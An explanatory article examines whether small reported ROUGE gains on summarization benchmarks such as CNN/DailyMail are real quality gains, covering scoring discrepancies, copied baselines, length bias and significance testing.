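# Whether a reported gain on a summarization benchmark is a real gain in quality

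## What a reported improvement consists of

A summarization system is a program that shortens a document, or several documents on one subject, while keeping the main content. For about twenty years, researchers have compared these systems mainly by ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a system's summary shares with one written by a person. A typical paper proposes a new system, reports a ROUGE score slightly above that of the best earlier system, and concludes that the new system summarizes better. The increase is often about half a point on a scale of 0 to 100.

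Most of the direct evidence on whether an increase in ROUGE reflects better summaries concerns news summarizers from before 2023. Researchers continued to use ROUGE after that, when large language models were writing many of the summaries. A survey in *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the summarization papers published in 2023 and 2024 at three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG).

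### From test set to table

Most of this evidence comes from CNN/DailyMail, a benchmark made up of articles from the two news outlets. It was built for question answering, and Nallapati and colleagues adapted it to summarization in 2016. Each article comes with bullet-point highlights from the news site. These highlights, joined end to end, serve as the reference summary, the human-written text against which a system's output is compared. The held-out test set has 11,490 articles with one reference each.

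Researchers run their system on all the test articles, compute ROUGE for each summary and average the results. They list this average, the system score, in a table beneath the scores of earlier systems. The reported gain is the difference between the new system's score and the score of the system it is compared with.

The references are not especially good summaries. In *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had three experts rate summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 5. The references averaged 3.77 for their choice of important content, while LEAD-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article, averaged 4.14. Many references contained material that was not in the article, such as links and teasers for other stories, and the joined bullets often failed to cohere. A system can therefore raise its ROUGE score by resembling a text that the experts thought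 mediocre.

### ROUGE by hand

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L, another common variant, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Each variant has a recall (the share of the reference's units that the summary contains) and a precision (the share of the summary's units that the reference contains). Papers on CNN/DailyMail usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of units in both texts.

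In an invented example, the reference is "The council approved a new bridge over the river on Monday," and a system writes "The council approved a bridge on Monday after a debate." Seven words match (*the*, *council*, *approved*, *a*, *bridge*, *on* and *Monday*). The system's second *a* does not count because the reference has only one. The system wrote ten words and the reference has eleven, so precision is 7/10, recall is 7/11, and F1 is 14/21, or 66.7 on the 0 to 100 scale.

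For ROUGE-2, the reference has ten word pairs and the summary has nine. Four match: *the council*, *council approved*, *approved a* and *on Monday*. The pair *a bridge* does not match because the reference has *a new* and *new bridge* instead. F1 is 8/19, or 42.1.

Here is the same calculation for two more candidates:

| Candidate summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved a bridge on Monday after a debate. | 66.7 | 42.1 |
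| At the start of the week, city leaders backed plans for another river crossing. | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| The council rejected a new bridge over the river on Monday. | 90.9 | 80.0 |

The second candidate is a fair paraphrase of the reference, but its only matches are *river* and *the* (twice). The third gets the central fact backwards and scores highest by a wide margin. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism, using a factually correct candidate that loses points for synonyms such as "main goal" and "primary purpose".

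Averaging over 11,490 articles cancels out some of the accidents that affect single sentences. If two systems paraphrase about equally often, unlucky word choices will lower both scores by about the same amount. But if one system habitually rewords the article while the other copies from it, the first may lose points on article after article, and a larger test set will only make the estimate of that penalty more precise. Metric bias is disagreement between metric scores and human judgments that would remain even with an unlimited supply of test documents, whereas noise from the particular documents tested shrinks as the test set grows.

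F1 can also hide obvious differences between summaries. A longer summary tends to gain recall and lose precision, so it may get the same score as a shorter one. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reports that two systems, GSum and GLOBAL, had very similar ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/DailyMail, although GSum's summaries were about 40% longer.

A ROUGE score of 100 is not a realistic ceiling, because two competent people summarizing the same article choose different facts and different words. *SummEval*'s 100 articles each have eleven human-written summaries, the original reference and ten by crowd workers. When *References Matter* scored each of these against the others, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5. Scores are therefore useful, if at all, for comparing systems, and a score in the forties does not mean that a system is 40% of the way to a perfect summary.

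### What people are asked to judge

Checking such a comparison requires some human measure of quality, and researchers have used several that do not measure the same thing.

The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), weights each fact by how many of several human summaries of the same material contain it. A system's score is the total weight of the facts in its summary, divided by the highest total possible for a summary of comparable size. *Overview of TAC 2010 Summarization Track* (Owczarzak and Dang, 2010) gives an example in which a summary contains facts of weight 3, 2, 1 and 1 and the highest possible total is 15, so the score is 7/15, or 0.467.

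Responsiveness is a single overall grade for a summary. NIST's *TAC 2011 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2011) describe it as combining content with linguistic quality. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that ran yearly summarization contests, gave the grade on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good".

Fabbri and colleagues collected relevance ratings for 16 systems. These ratings also run from 1 to 5, but they measure only whether the summary selects the article's important content. Raters see the source article and mark down redundancy and excess detail.

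Counting matched facts adapts the pyramid idea to datasets with only one reference. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) split each reference into short statements, about ten on average, and had crowd workers mark those that could be inferred from the system's summary. For one football report there were 13 statements, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto and that Thomas Müller led the celebrations with a megaphone. The summary from BART, a pretrained language model, supported seven of them, so it scored 7/13, or 0.54. Liu and colleagues later refined the procedure and added a version that penalizes summaries longer than the reference.

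Human judgments are expensive. Fabbri's group and Bhandari's group each collected them for 100 of the 11,490 test articles, so in most comparisons the human judgments cover less than 1% of the articles used to compute ROUGE scores.

### Agreement between two rankings

Given a ROUGE score and a human score for each of several systems, the natural question is how often the two put a pair of systems in the same order. The share of pairs on which they agree is the pairwise accuracy. Most papers report a relative of it, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no association) to 1 (identical rankings). Write *P* for the number of pairs that both measures order the same way and *Q* for the number that they order differently. Without ties,

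tau = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*), and pairwise accuracy = *P* / (*P* + *Q*) = (1 + tau) / 2.

With ties the denominator of tau changes slightly and the conversion becomes approximate.

Some of the systems in *SummEval* serve as examples here. NEUSUM and RNES build summaries by selecting whole sentences from the article, Pointer Generator writes its own sentences but can copy words, and T5 is a large pretrained model.

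| System | ROUGE-1 | Expert relevance rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 44.79 | 4.23 |
| NEUSUM | 41.30 | 3.82 |
| RNES | 40.88 | 4.06 |
| LEAD-3 | 39.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer Generator | 39.21 | 3.55 |

Five systems form ten pairs. Both columns put T5 first and Pointer Generator last, so they agree on the seven pairs that include either system. They disagree on the three pairs among NEUSUM, RNES and LEAD-3. Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and pairwise accuracy is 70%. These are the same result on different scales, though 0.4 may sound worse than 70%. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

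*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that, across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 has a tau of 0.45 with the relevance ratings in *SummEval* and 0.73 with Bhandari's counts of matched facts. This means ROUGE-1 ranks about 72% of pairs in the same order as the relevance ratings and about 86% in the same order as the fact counts. Both sets include many pairs with very different ROUGE scores, and agreement is much lower on pairs with close scores.

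Tau can also measure how well ROUGE rankings agree with each other when the references change. *References Matter* ranked 20 systems on the *SummEval* articles by ROUGE-1, using one randomly drawn human summary per article as the reference, and repeated the draw 100 times. The average tau between two of these rankings was 0.51, which means that changing only the reference summaries reversed the order of about one pair of systems in four. The rankings used only 100 articles, so some of this instability would probably disappear on a full test set, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the references.

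### How large the reported gains are

The best available figure for a typical gain comes from an appendix to the paper by Deutsch and colleagues. They collected papers from 2020 and 2021 at ACL-family conferences that had "summary" or "summarization" in the title, proposed a new system and compared systems by ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail. From each they took the ROUGE-1 scores of the two best systems on the test set, leaving out ablations (comparisons of a system with a stripped-down copy of itself). The 23 differences average 0.49 points and range from 0.12 to 1.28, with twelve below 0.5. One difference is misprinted as 0.43 when the scores are 0.32 apart, but correcting it leaves the average at 0.49.

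Liu and colleagues found that CNN/DailyMail references average about 55 words and BART's summaries average 71. If those lengths stay fixed, a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 amounts to about 0.3 more matching words per summary, or roughly one more word shared with the reference in every three summaries. The extra word could be the name of the winning team or a function word such as *the*.

The survey measures the difference between the top two systems in each paper, which is not always an improvement, because in at least three of the 23 rows the paper's own system scored lower. ASGARD scored 43.93 against 44.16 for BART, Huang and Kurohashi's system scored 43.61 against 43.77 for the earlier DiscoBERT, and the method of Xing and colleagues scored 40.88 against 41.00 for a simple shuffling approach. These are the three smallest differences in the survey, and excluding them raises the average to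 about 0.53, or 0.54 with the printed slip left in. In another row, both systems are variants of the same new method, so the difference does not measure the distance to earlier work.

None of this undermines how Deutsch and colleagues used the number. They wanted to know how far apart systems are when researchers compare them in practice, and about half a point is a fair answer for news summarization in those two years. But it would be a mistake to quote 0.49 as the average amount by which a new system beat the previous best, and a bigger mistake to apply it to other datasets or to language models that weren't trained on CNN/DailyMail.

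### Three things "real" can mean

Deutsch and colleagues write that "not every reported improvement is real". The word "real" can mean at least three things, and a gain may be real in one sense but not in another.

On a modest reading, a reported improvement means that the new system would also score higher on new documents of the same kind. Deutsch and colleagues call the score a system would get on an unlimited supply of such documents its "oracle" score, so the gain is real in this sense if the new system's oracle score is higher. To test this, one checks that both scores come from the same articles, references and scoring program, and then runs a significance test over the test documents. If the claim is meant to cover the method and not just one trained copy of it, the system must also be trained several times. Because the claim is only about ROUGE and no human reads the summaries, the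 new system could pass all these checks and still write worse summaries.

Most readers of a paper probably have a more ambitious reading in mind, that people would judge the new system's summaries better on average. From here on, "real gain" means a difference in the average judgment that people would give if enough of them judged enough summaries under a stated protocol. The table above shows how much this can differ from the modest reading. NEUSUM beat LEAD-3 by 1.36 points of ROUGE-1, nearly three times the typical reported gain, but the experts rated its relevance 0.32 lower. Past agreement between ROUGE and people on pairs of similar systems indicates how likely a given gain is to be real, and a new human evaluation of the two systems tests it directly. Ratings from a language model are evidence of a real gain only to the extent that they predict people's judgments.

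The evaluation protocol has to be stated because human judgments of summaries depend on it. Liu and colleagues had people evaluate summaries both against the reference and against the article alone, and the correlation between the two sets of results was near zero. A system may therefore match more of the reference's facts without people preferring its summaries overall, so a paper that claims people prefer its summaries should say what those people were asked.

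Finally, a gain can be real in the sense of being large enough to matter to someone who reads the summaries. Fabbri's experts gave BART an average relevance of 4.25 and one version of Pegasus, another pretrained model, 4.27. Even if a very large study confirmed that people on average rate Pegasus 0.02 higher, it is hard to believe that any reader would notice the difference. Statistical significance does not show that a difference matters, since with enough data a test will detect a difference of any size. Deciding whether a gain matters requires an estimate of the difference in human judgments, with its margin of error, and a decision about the smallest difference worth having. That decision depends on how the summaries will be used. A missing fact that hardly matters in a summary of a football report could matter a great deal in a summary of a patient's records.

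## Checking that the two scores can be compared

Papers report different ROUGE-1 scores on the CNN/DailyMail test set for LEAD-3, the baseline that copies the first three sentences of an article, even though it involves no training or randomness. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports 40.1, *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2020) reports 40.23, and *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reports 40.34. The spread is about half of a typical reported gain. It presumably comes from differences in how each group split the articles into sentences, prepared the text and ran the scoring program.

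Discrepancies in scoring do little harm when they affect both systems in a comparison equally. But when researchers score their own system and copy the baseline's score from an older paper, any difference between the two scoring procedures becomes part of the reported gain.

### How much researchers leave out

Grusky tried to find out how often a reader could tell whether two scoring procedures match. The study collected 110,689 publication records from the ACL Anthology and five machine learning conferences, obtained the full text of 100,582 papers, and identified 2,834 that computed ROUGE. It used automatic text patterns to label what each paper disclosed about its scoring, then corrected the labels by manual review. Grusky also inspected 831 code releases. The papers were published through the end of 2022 and include work on image captioning and question answering as well as summarization.

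Only 5% of the papers list their ROUGE settings, 35% name the software package, and 12% come with code that contains a usable ROUGE evaluation. Grusky counted a paper as reproducible if it named a package and its settings, named a package that has no settings, or came with complete evaluation code. 568 papers, or 20%, met at least one of these conditions. Grusky compares this with the 39% of psychology studies that replicated in a well-known 2015 project, but the comparison is unfair because the psychologists repeated the experiments, whereas Grusky checked whether the necessary details were present and did not run any of the code.

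The scoring software was often faulty. Grusky tested 17 packages against ROUGE-1.5.5, the original program, on about 13,000 LEAD-3 summaries. Only one package matched the original throughout, and its distributors bundle it with a faulty package of the same name. Of the 999 papers that name their software, 755 (76%) name a package with errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers are affected, assuming that researchers who don't name their package choose faulty ones about as often as those who do.

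The number of summarization papers with a materially wrong ROUGE-1 score is probably well below 2,000, though nobody knows how far below. Grusky's tests count how many summaries a package scores differently from the original, not how large the differences are, and a package fails if any of its variants is off. Google's package, named in 183 of the papers, made no errors on ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 without stemming (reducing words to their stems). With stemming, it scored 14% of summaries wrong on ROUGE-1 and 6% on ROUGE-2. Another popular package, named in 125 papers, always applies stemming, so its scores were correct for anyone who wanted stemming. The most popular package, named in 221 papers, computes only ROUGE-L and is mainly a tool for captioning.

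But some of the defects are very large. One package treats every character as a word, and when Grusky used it to score LEAD-3, the score rose from 40.34 to 73.89, 26 points above BRIO, the strongest real system in the comparison.

### Settings that move the score

Grusky measured the effect of legitimate settings by scoring LEAD-3 on the CNN/DailyMail development set with ROUGE-1.5.5. Each test changed one choice from the standard configuration, which was F1 without stemming. For the two truncation rows, Grusky compared recall scores.

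| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Leave out stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Weight recall above precision (F1.2) | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Ignore sentence breaks | no effect | no effect | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at every period | no effect | no effect | −3.44 |
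| Truncate to 100 words | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Truncate to 75 bytes | −27.92 | −12.93 | −33.44 |

Grusky found that the top five CNN/DailyMail systems differed by an average of 0.50 ROUGE-1 points, almost the same as the typical gain in the survey by Deutsch and colleagues. Stemming alone changes the score by more than three times that much.

Stemming lets different forms of a word match. The invented reference in the previous section was "The council approved a new bridge over the river on Monday." If a system writes "The council approves new bridges over the river on Monday," eight words match without stemming, and ROUGE-1 is 16/21, or 76.2. With stemming, *approves* also matches *approved* and *bridges* matches *bridge*, which raises the score to 20/21, or 95.2. Grusky suspects that about half of all published scores use stemming.

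Removing stopwords, which are common words such as *the* and *of*, lowers the score because they match easily. LEAD-3's recall is much higher than its F1 because its summaries are longer than the references. The F1.2 row reproduces a bug in the captioning package, whose developers seem to have confused two options of the original program.

Sentence breaks affect only ROUGE-L. The original program looks for matching word sequences sentence by sentence. If a package treats the whole summary as one sentence, a single sequence has to run through the entire text in order, so a summary that presents the same facts in a different order loses most of its score.

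These numbers come from one simple system on one dataset, and other systems will respond differently. They are still large enough to cast doubt on some well-known comparisons. BART and Pegasus appear tied, with published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17. According to Grusky, the Pegasus score appears to include stemming and the BART score does not. If stemming helped BART even half as much as it helped LEAD-3, BART would be ahead by most of a point. But Grusky inferred the settings from the papers, their code and the history of the software, and did not rescore either system's summaries. The possible mismatch is a reason to rescore them, but it doesn't establish that BART is ahead.

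### One contest entry with three scores

Papers reported different scores for the same system even before neural summarization. At DUC 2004, one of the yearly summarization contests, systems had to summarize 50 sets of about ten news articles each. The best official entry was CLASSY 04, and later researchers often used it as a baseline. In 2014, Hong, Conroy and colleagues, in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, looked up its ROUGE-1 recall and found 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8 in three different papers. They attributed the differences to ROUGE settings but didn't say which setting produced which score. Different length limits probably contributed, since the contest limited summaries to 665 bytes, while many later researchers cut them to 100 words.

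Hong and colleagues then collected the summaries produced by twelve systems and scored them all with one configuration. CLASSY 04 got 37.62 and a newer system, ICSISumm, got 38.41, a gain of 0.79. If ICSISumm's developers had instead compared their 38.41 with a published CLASSY 04 score, they could have reported a gain of 7.6 points, a gain of 0.1 or a loss of 0.7, depending on which paper they took the score from. The twelve systems' scores spanned only 4.5 points, about half the spread in the published scores of CLASSY 04 alone.

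Using the same settings for every system removes this error, but the choice of settings can still determine which system ranks first. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, compared 192 configurations of ROUGE with human assessments from DUC 2004 and found correlations ranging from 0.293 to 0.786. Graham then took twelve systems that Hong and colleagues had ranked by ROUGE-2 recall and rescored them with the best of these variants, ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stopwords. DPP moved from fourth to first, and OCCAMS V fell from second to seventh.

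Graham chose the winning variant after seeing how all 192 performed on the same contest, and many of the others were statistically indistinguishable from it, so there is no strong case for using it on other data. Still, the reversal shows that a small lead under one reasonable configuration may disappear under another. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the configuration before they see the results, or by reporting results for several.

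Scores from a language model also depend on settings, such as the prompt. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites evidence that rewording a prompt, sometimes by as little as one extra space, can significantly change a model's output. Providers can also withdraw a model, after which nobody can reproduce its scores.

### Copied and rerun baselines

The survey by Deutsch and colleagues lists BART in two rows, with a ROUGE-1 score of 44.16 in one and 44.66 in the other. Both scores are nominally for the same system on the same benchmark, but they differ by half a point, which is as large as the survey's average gain.

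The 44.16 comes from the ASGARD paper by Huang and colleagues, and the 44.66 comes from *GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020). *GSum* lists BART twice. One row has scores of 44.16 for ROUGE-1, 21.28 for ROUGE-2 and 40.90 for ROUGE-L, credited to *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the model. The other row, "BART (Ours)", has 44.66, 21.53 and 41.35. Huang and colleagues give the same three scores as the credited row, so they almost certainly copied them. The survey is therefore comparing a copied score with one from a rerun.

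It is less clear why the rerun scored higher, and Dou and colleagues do not explain it. A change in stemming may be part of the reason. Grusky reports that the package Lewis and colleagues appear to have used began to apply stemming by default in 2020, between the two papers. But stemming added 1.68 points to LEAD-3, much more than the 0.50 here, and when Dou and colleagues reran another system, BertAbs, it scored slightly below the published result (41.58 against 41.72). If they scored both reruns the same way, a scoring method that gives higher results cannot fully explain the increase. Differences in training or text generation, or random variation between training runs, could also contribute.

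Dou and colleagues handled the discrepancy well. Their system, GSum, scored 45.94, and they claimed a gain of 1.28 over the rerun of BART when they could have claimed 1.78 over BART's published score. The choice of BART score also affects which earlier system counts as the best. MatchSum, which selects sentences from the article, had a published score of 44.41, above BART's published score but below the rerun.

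This makes the gains in three other papers in the survey look less secure. HAHSum, DifferSum and a compressed version of MatchSum scored between 44.68 and 44.70, and each paper compared its score with MatchSum's 44.41. A plain BART at 44.66 would have nearly erased all three leads, provided its score came from a comparable procedure. The tables alone don't show whether it did.

A baseline can also be too weak because it received less training than the new system. Huang and colleagues trained versions of their system with and without its main innovation, a graph of the people and events in the article. They also tried an extra training stage that rewards the model for a higher ROUGE score.

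| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 39.55 | 17.89 |
| No graph, ROUGE reward | 41.37 | 17.63 |
| Graph | 40.38 | 18.40 |
| Graph, ROUGE reward | 43.10 | 17.58 |

With equal training, the graph adds 0.83 ROUGE-1 points without the reward and 1.73 with it. Comparing the rewarded graph version with the plain baseline would give a gain of 3.55 points, much of which has nothing to do with the graph, because the reward alone adds 1.82 points to the version without a graph. That is nearly four times the typical gain, yet the same version's ROUGE-2 score falls. Huang and colleagues published results for all four versions, so readers can make the fair comparison, which is impossible when a paper gives only the best version of the new system and an old version of the baseline.

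Finally, two papers may use the same dataset name for different tests. Both of these papers also report results on New York Times articles, but Dou and colleagues tested on 6,495 articles and Huang and colleagues on 32,703, and their training sets differed too, so their scores on that benchmark are not comparable. On CNN/DailyMail, Dou and colleagues count 11,489 test articles instead of 11,490, which is harmless because one article can't change the average by even 0.01.

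### Longer summaries

Comparing two scores can mislead even if they pass all of these tests, because ROUGE depends on summary length. The organizers of the early contests avoided this problem by setting a length limit. After 2015, most developers of neural systems dropped the limit and switched from recall to F1, arguing that F1 penalizes summaries that are too long.

Sun and colleagues found that, at typical lengths, longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE F1 scores. They varied the length of summaries from four systems on CNN/DailyMail, including one that picks sentences from the article at random. F1 rose steeply at first and declined gently once summaries grew past about 100 words. The 16 published systems and baselines they examined averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which extra length can still raise the score. Across that range, the random system gained about five ROUGE-1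 points from length alone. The effect remained when they compared meaning instead of word overlap. Using five kinds of text embedding (numerical representations of meaning), they found that the similarity between opening sentences and references also increased with length up to about 100 words.

Their remedy is to divide a system's F1 by the F1 of the random system at the same average length:

normalized ROUGE = F1 of the system / F1 of random sentences of equal average length.

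A value of 1.40 means that the system scores 40% above random selection. Here are some of their results, with ROUGE-1 on the 0 to 100 scale:

| System | Words | ROUGE-1 | Random ROUGE-1 | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD-3 | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| Pointer Generator with coverage | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.40 |
| Latent extractive | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |
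| Bottom-up | 55 | 41.2 | 27.2 | 1.52 |

Normalization reverses some published conclusions. The Pointer Generator, which had lost to LEAD-3, now beats it. Compressing the sentences chosen by the latent extractive system had seemed to lower the score by 4.7 points, but the compressed version now ranks third of the 16. Other conclusions still hold. The latent extractive system still beats LEAD-3, whose summaries are about the same length, and the bottom-up system remains near the top despite its short summaries.

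The normalized ranking isn't necessarily correct. Sun and colleagues concede that a system with short summaries can more easily beat random selection by a wide margin, so normalizing may replace a bias toward long summaries with a bias toward short ones. They also conclude from the normalized scores that LEAD-3 is considerably worse than the Pointer Generator. But the experts in *SummEval*, who marked down excess detail, rated LEAD-3 well above what appears to be the same version of the Pointer Generator, and plain ROUGE ranks the two systems in the same order as the experts.

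A more basic objection to adjusting for length is that readers may want the longer summary. In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, crowd workers rated six systems on 60 news articles, and the correlation between a system's average summary length and its informativeness rating was 0.96. The researchers then showed workers the opening sentences of articles at four lengths. As the average length increased from 38 to 92.5 words, informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale, while verbosity ratings followed no clear pattern. If the extra sentences contain facts that readers want, adjusting the score to remove the benefit of length makes little sense.

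But the workers were rating how well a summary captured the key points, and adding sentences can hardly hurt on that question. Someone who wants only the gist might prefer a shorter summary. Because of the length effect, a higher score may only mean that the system has learned to write more. To show that it has a better method of choosing content, researchers need to compare summaries of similar length. This needn't require new references, since Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, concluded that existing benchmarks may be enough to evaluate summaries of varying length.

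Later researchers have handled length in different ways, none of which can be used to determine how long a summary should be. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), human judges chose the summary that made better use of its length. In *Length Does Matter* (2023), Guo and Vosoughi found length bias in existing summarization metrics and proposed a statistical correction that brought most of them closer to human ratings of coherence. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) restricts its comparisons to articles whose human summaries contain 95 to 105 words.

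### The checks in order

For a reported gain in ROUGE, the following order deals with the largest and cheapest sources of error first.

1. **Rescore the same outputs.** Obtain the summaries that both systems wrote for the test set and score them together. If the baseline's summaries are unavailable, generate them again from the released model. A copied score with unknown settings is weak evidence for any ROUGE-1 gain below about 1.7 points, since stemming alone moved LEAD-3 by that much.
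2. **Use one package and one configuration.** Record the package version, stemming, stopwords, sentence splitting, truncation, and whether the score is recall or F1. Scoring a small sample with ROUGE-1.5.5 as well will expose most defects.
3. **Confirm the test split.** Compare the number of articles and, if possible, their identifiers. Check that both groups prepared the articles and references in the same way.
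4. **Tune the baseline equally.** Give it the same pretrained starting model, the same search for good settings and any extra training that the new system received, including a ROUGE reward.
5. **Report the lengths.** State the average number of words for both systems and for the references. If one system writes noticeably more, repeat the comparison at equal length. A gain that disappears there may still please readers, but it comes from writing longer summaries.

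## Testing whether the gap exceeds chance

Two equally good systems tested under identical conditions will almost always get different scores, because one will happen to suit the articles in the test set better. A significance test estimates the probability, called the p-value, that this sampling noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

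### Pairing by article

Some articles are hard for every system. At NIST's 2010 contest, systems summarized 46 sets of news articles. *Ranking Human and Machine Summarization Systems* (Rankel, Conroy and colleagues, 2011) found that the ratings for one set differed significantly from those for 30 of the others. If a test treats the two systems' scores as unrelated samples, these differences in difficulty can hide the difference between the systems.

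Here are invented ROUGE-1 scores for two systems on six articles:

| Article | Old system | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| 2 | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| 3 | 41 | 46 | +5 |
| 4 | 38 | 35 | −3 |
| 5 | 58 | 67 | +9 |
| 6 | 45 | 49 | +4 |
| Average | 44 | 47 | +3 |

Each system's scores span about 30 points, while the differences span only 12. The standard error, which is the typical error in an average due to sampling, is 6.6 points if the two columns count as unrelated samples. It falls to 1.7 if the calculation uses the differences. The general rule is

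Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old).

When both systems do well on the same articles, the covariance is large and cancels most of the variance.

Rankel and colleagues compared paired and unpaired t-tests on all 2,145 pairs of summarizers, human and machine, from the 2008 contest. With ROUGE-2 scores, the unpaired test found 1,243 significant differences and the paired test found 1,453. The extra detections could have been false alarms, so they also looked at the 464 pairs of one human and one machine, which clearly differed in quality at the time. Human ratings showed a significant difference in all 464 pairs. With ROUGE-2, the unpaired test found one in 375 pairs and the paired test in 409.

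### The tests step by step

The **paired t-test** divides the average difference by its standard error. Here the result is 3/1.65, or 1.8, which gives a p-value of 0.13 with six articles. The test assumes that the average difference is normally distributed over repeated samples, which is safe to assume with thousands of articles.

The **permutation test** assumes that if the systems are equally good, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable on every article. Swapping them reverses the sign of that article's difference. Six differences allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and in ten of these the average difference is at least 3 points above or below zero. The p-value is therefore 10/64, or about 0.16. With thousands of articles there are too many combinations to list, so the program draws a few thousand at random.

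The **paired bootstrap** uses the test articles as a stand-in for all the articles that could have been in the test set. It draws six articles with replacement and averages their differences. One draw might contain articles 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6, with an average of +1.2. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval for the gain, and the gain is significant if the interval excludes zero. Unlike a p-value, the interval also gives a range of plausible sizes for the gain.

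The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks with their signs. The sum here is 2 + 1 + 5 − 3 + 6 + 4 = 15. Ten of the 64 sign combinations give a sum at least this far from zero, so the p-value is again 0.16. The largest difference, +9, counts as 6 and would still count as 6 if it were +90. This limits the influence of a few odd articles, but the test no longer compares averages. A system that scores slightly higher on most articles and much lower on a few could pass the test with a lower average ROUGE score than the other system.

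Papers report averages, so a permutation, bootstrap or t-test is usually a better fit than Wilcoxon. A comparison of five tests on search-engine results (abstract on Paper Digest) found little practical difference between these three and advised against Wilcoxon for comparing averages. The choice may matter little for summarization, since Rankel and colleagues found 1,459 significant pairs with Wilcoxon and 1,453 with the paired t-test. In machine translation, Riezler and Maxwell found the permutation test somewhat less likely than the bootstrap to find a difference significant (*On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, 2005).

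### What a large test set does to the result

The 3-point gap on six articles is not significant, but a half-point gap on a full test set usually is. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the per-article differences divided by the square root of the number of articles. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 ROUGE points:

| Articles | Standard error | A 0.5-point gap, in standard errors |
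|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 11,490 | 0.093 | 5.4 |

A gap is significant at the usual level if it exceeds about two standard errors.

The standard deviation of 10 is only an illustration, but it is plausible. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, analyzed the ROUGE-1 scores of a CNN/DailyMail summarizer trained under many settings. The variation left after accounting for the article and the settings had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If this remaining variation is independent for two systems, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 9.6. The conclusion does not depend on the exact value, since a half-point gap on the full test set would miss significance only if the standard deviation exceeded 27.

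With a standard deviation of 10, the smallest significant gap on the full test set is about 0.18 points. Of the 23 differences in the survey by Deutsch and colleagues, 21 are larger. The other two, 0.12 and 0.16, come from papers whose own system scored lower than an earlier one. If the scores were comparable, every lead that a new system held over an earlier one in the survey would therefore probably have been significant.

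Deutsch and colleagues measured the effect of test-set size by resampling the articles 1,000 times. For ROUGE and two other metrics, scoring systems on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human judgments cut the variance of the system scores by about 99%. This matches the formula, because 100 is 0.9% of 11,490. Two rankings from different samples of 100 articles typically had a tau between 0.6 and 0.8, so they disagreed on 10 to 20% of pairs of systems. With samples of 11,490, tau approached 1 and the rankings barely changed.

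A reader learns little from a significant result on CNN/DailyMail that they could not have guessed. The result shows that the gap in ROUGE is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the summaries are better, because a half-point bias in ROUGE toward one system's style will pass the test as easily as a real improvement.

### Small test sets and missing tests

Significance tests are more informative when there are few documents. In *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) used the bootstrap to compare every pair of the 58 systems in NIST's 2008 contest, on 48 collections of articles. Larger gains generally had smaller p-values. Of the 47 comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, 95% had gains below 1.10 ROUGE points, so as a rule of thumb, a gain of 1.10 on that test set would probably be significant.

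The threshold does not apply to CNN/DailyMail, where much smaller gaps are significant. Even on the 2008 data it is only a rough guide, because many pairs of systems from the same research group reached significance with smaller gains. Their outputs were probably more alike, which makes the differences less variable. In lecture slides that discuss these results, *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, O'Connor (2018) lists problems that such a test does not address, including tuning a system on the test set and reusing one test set across many papers.

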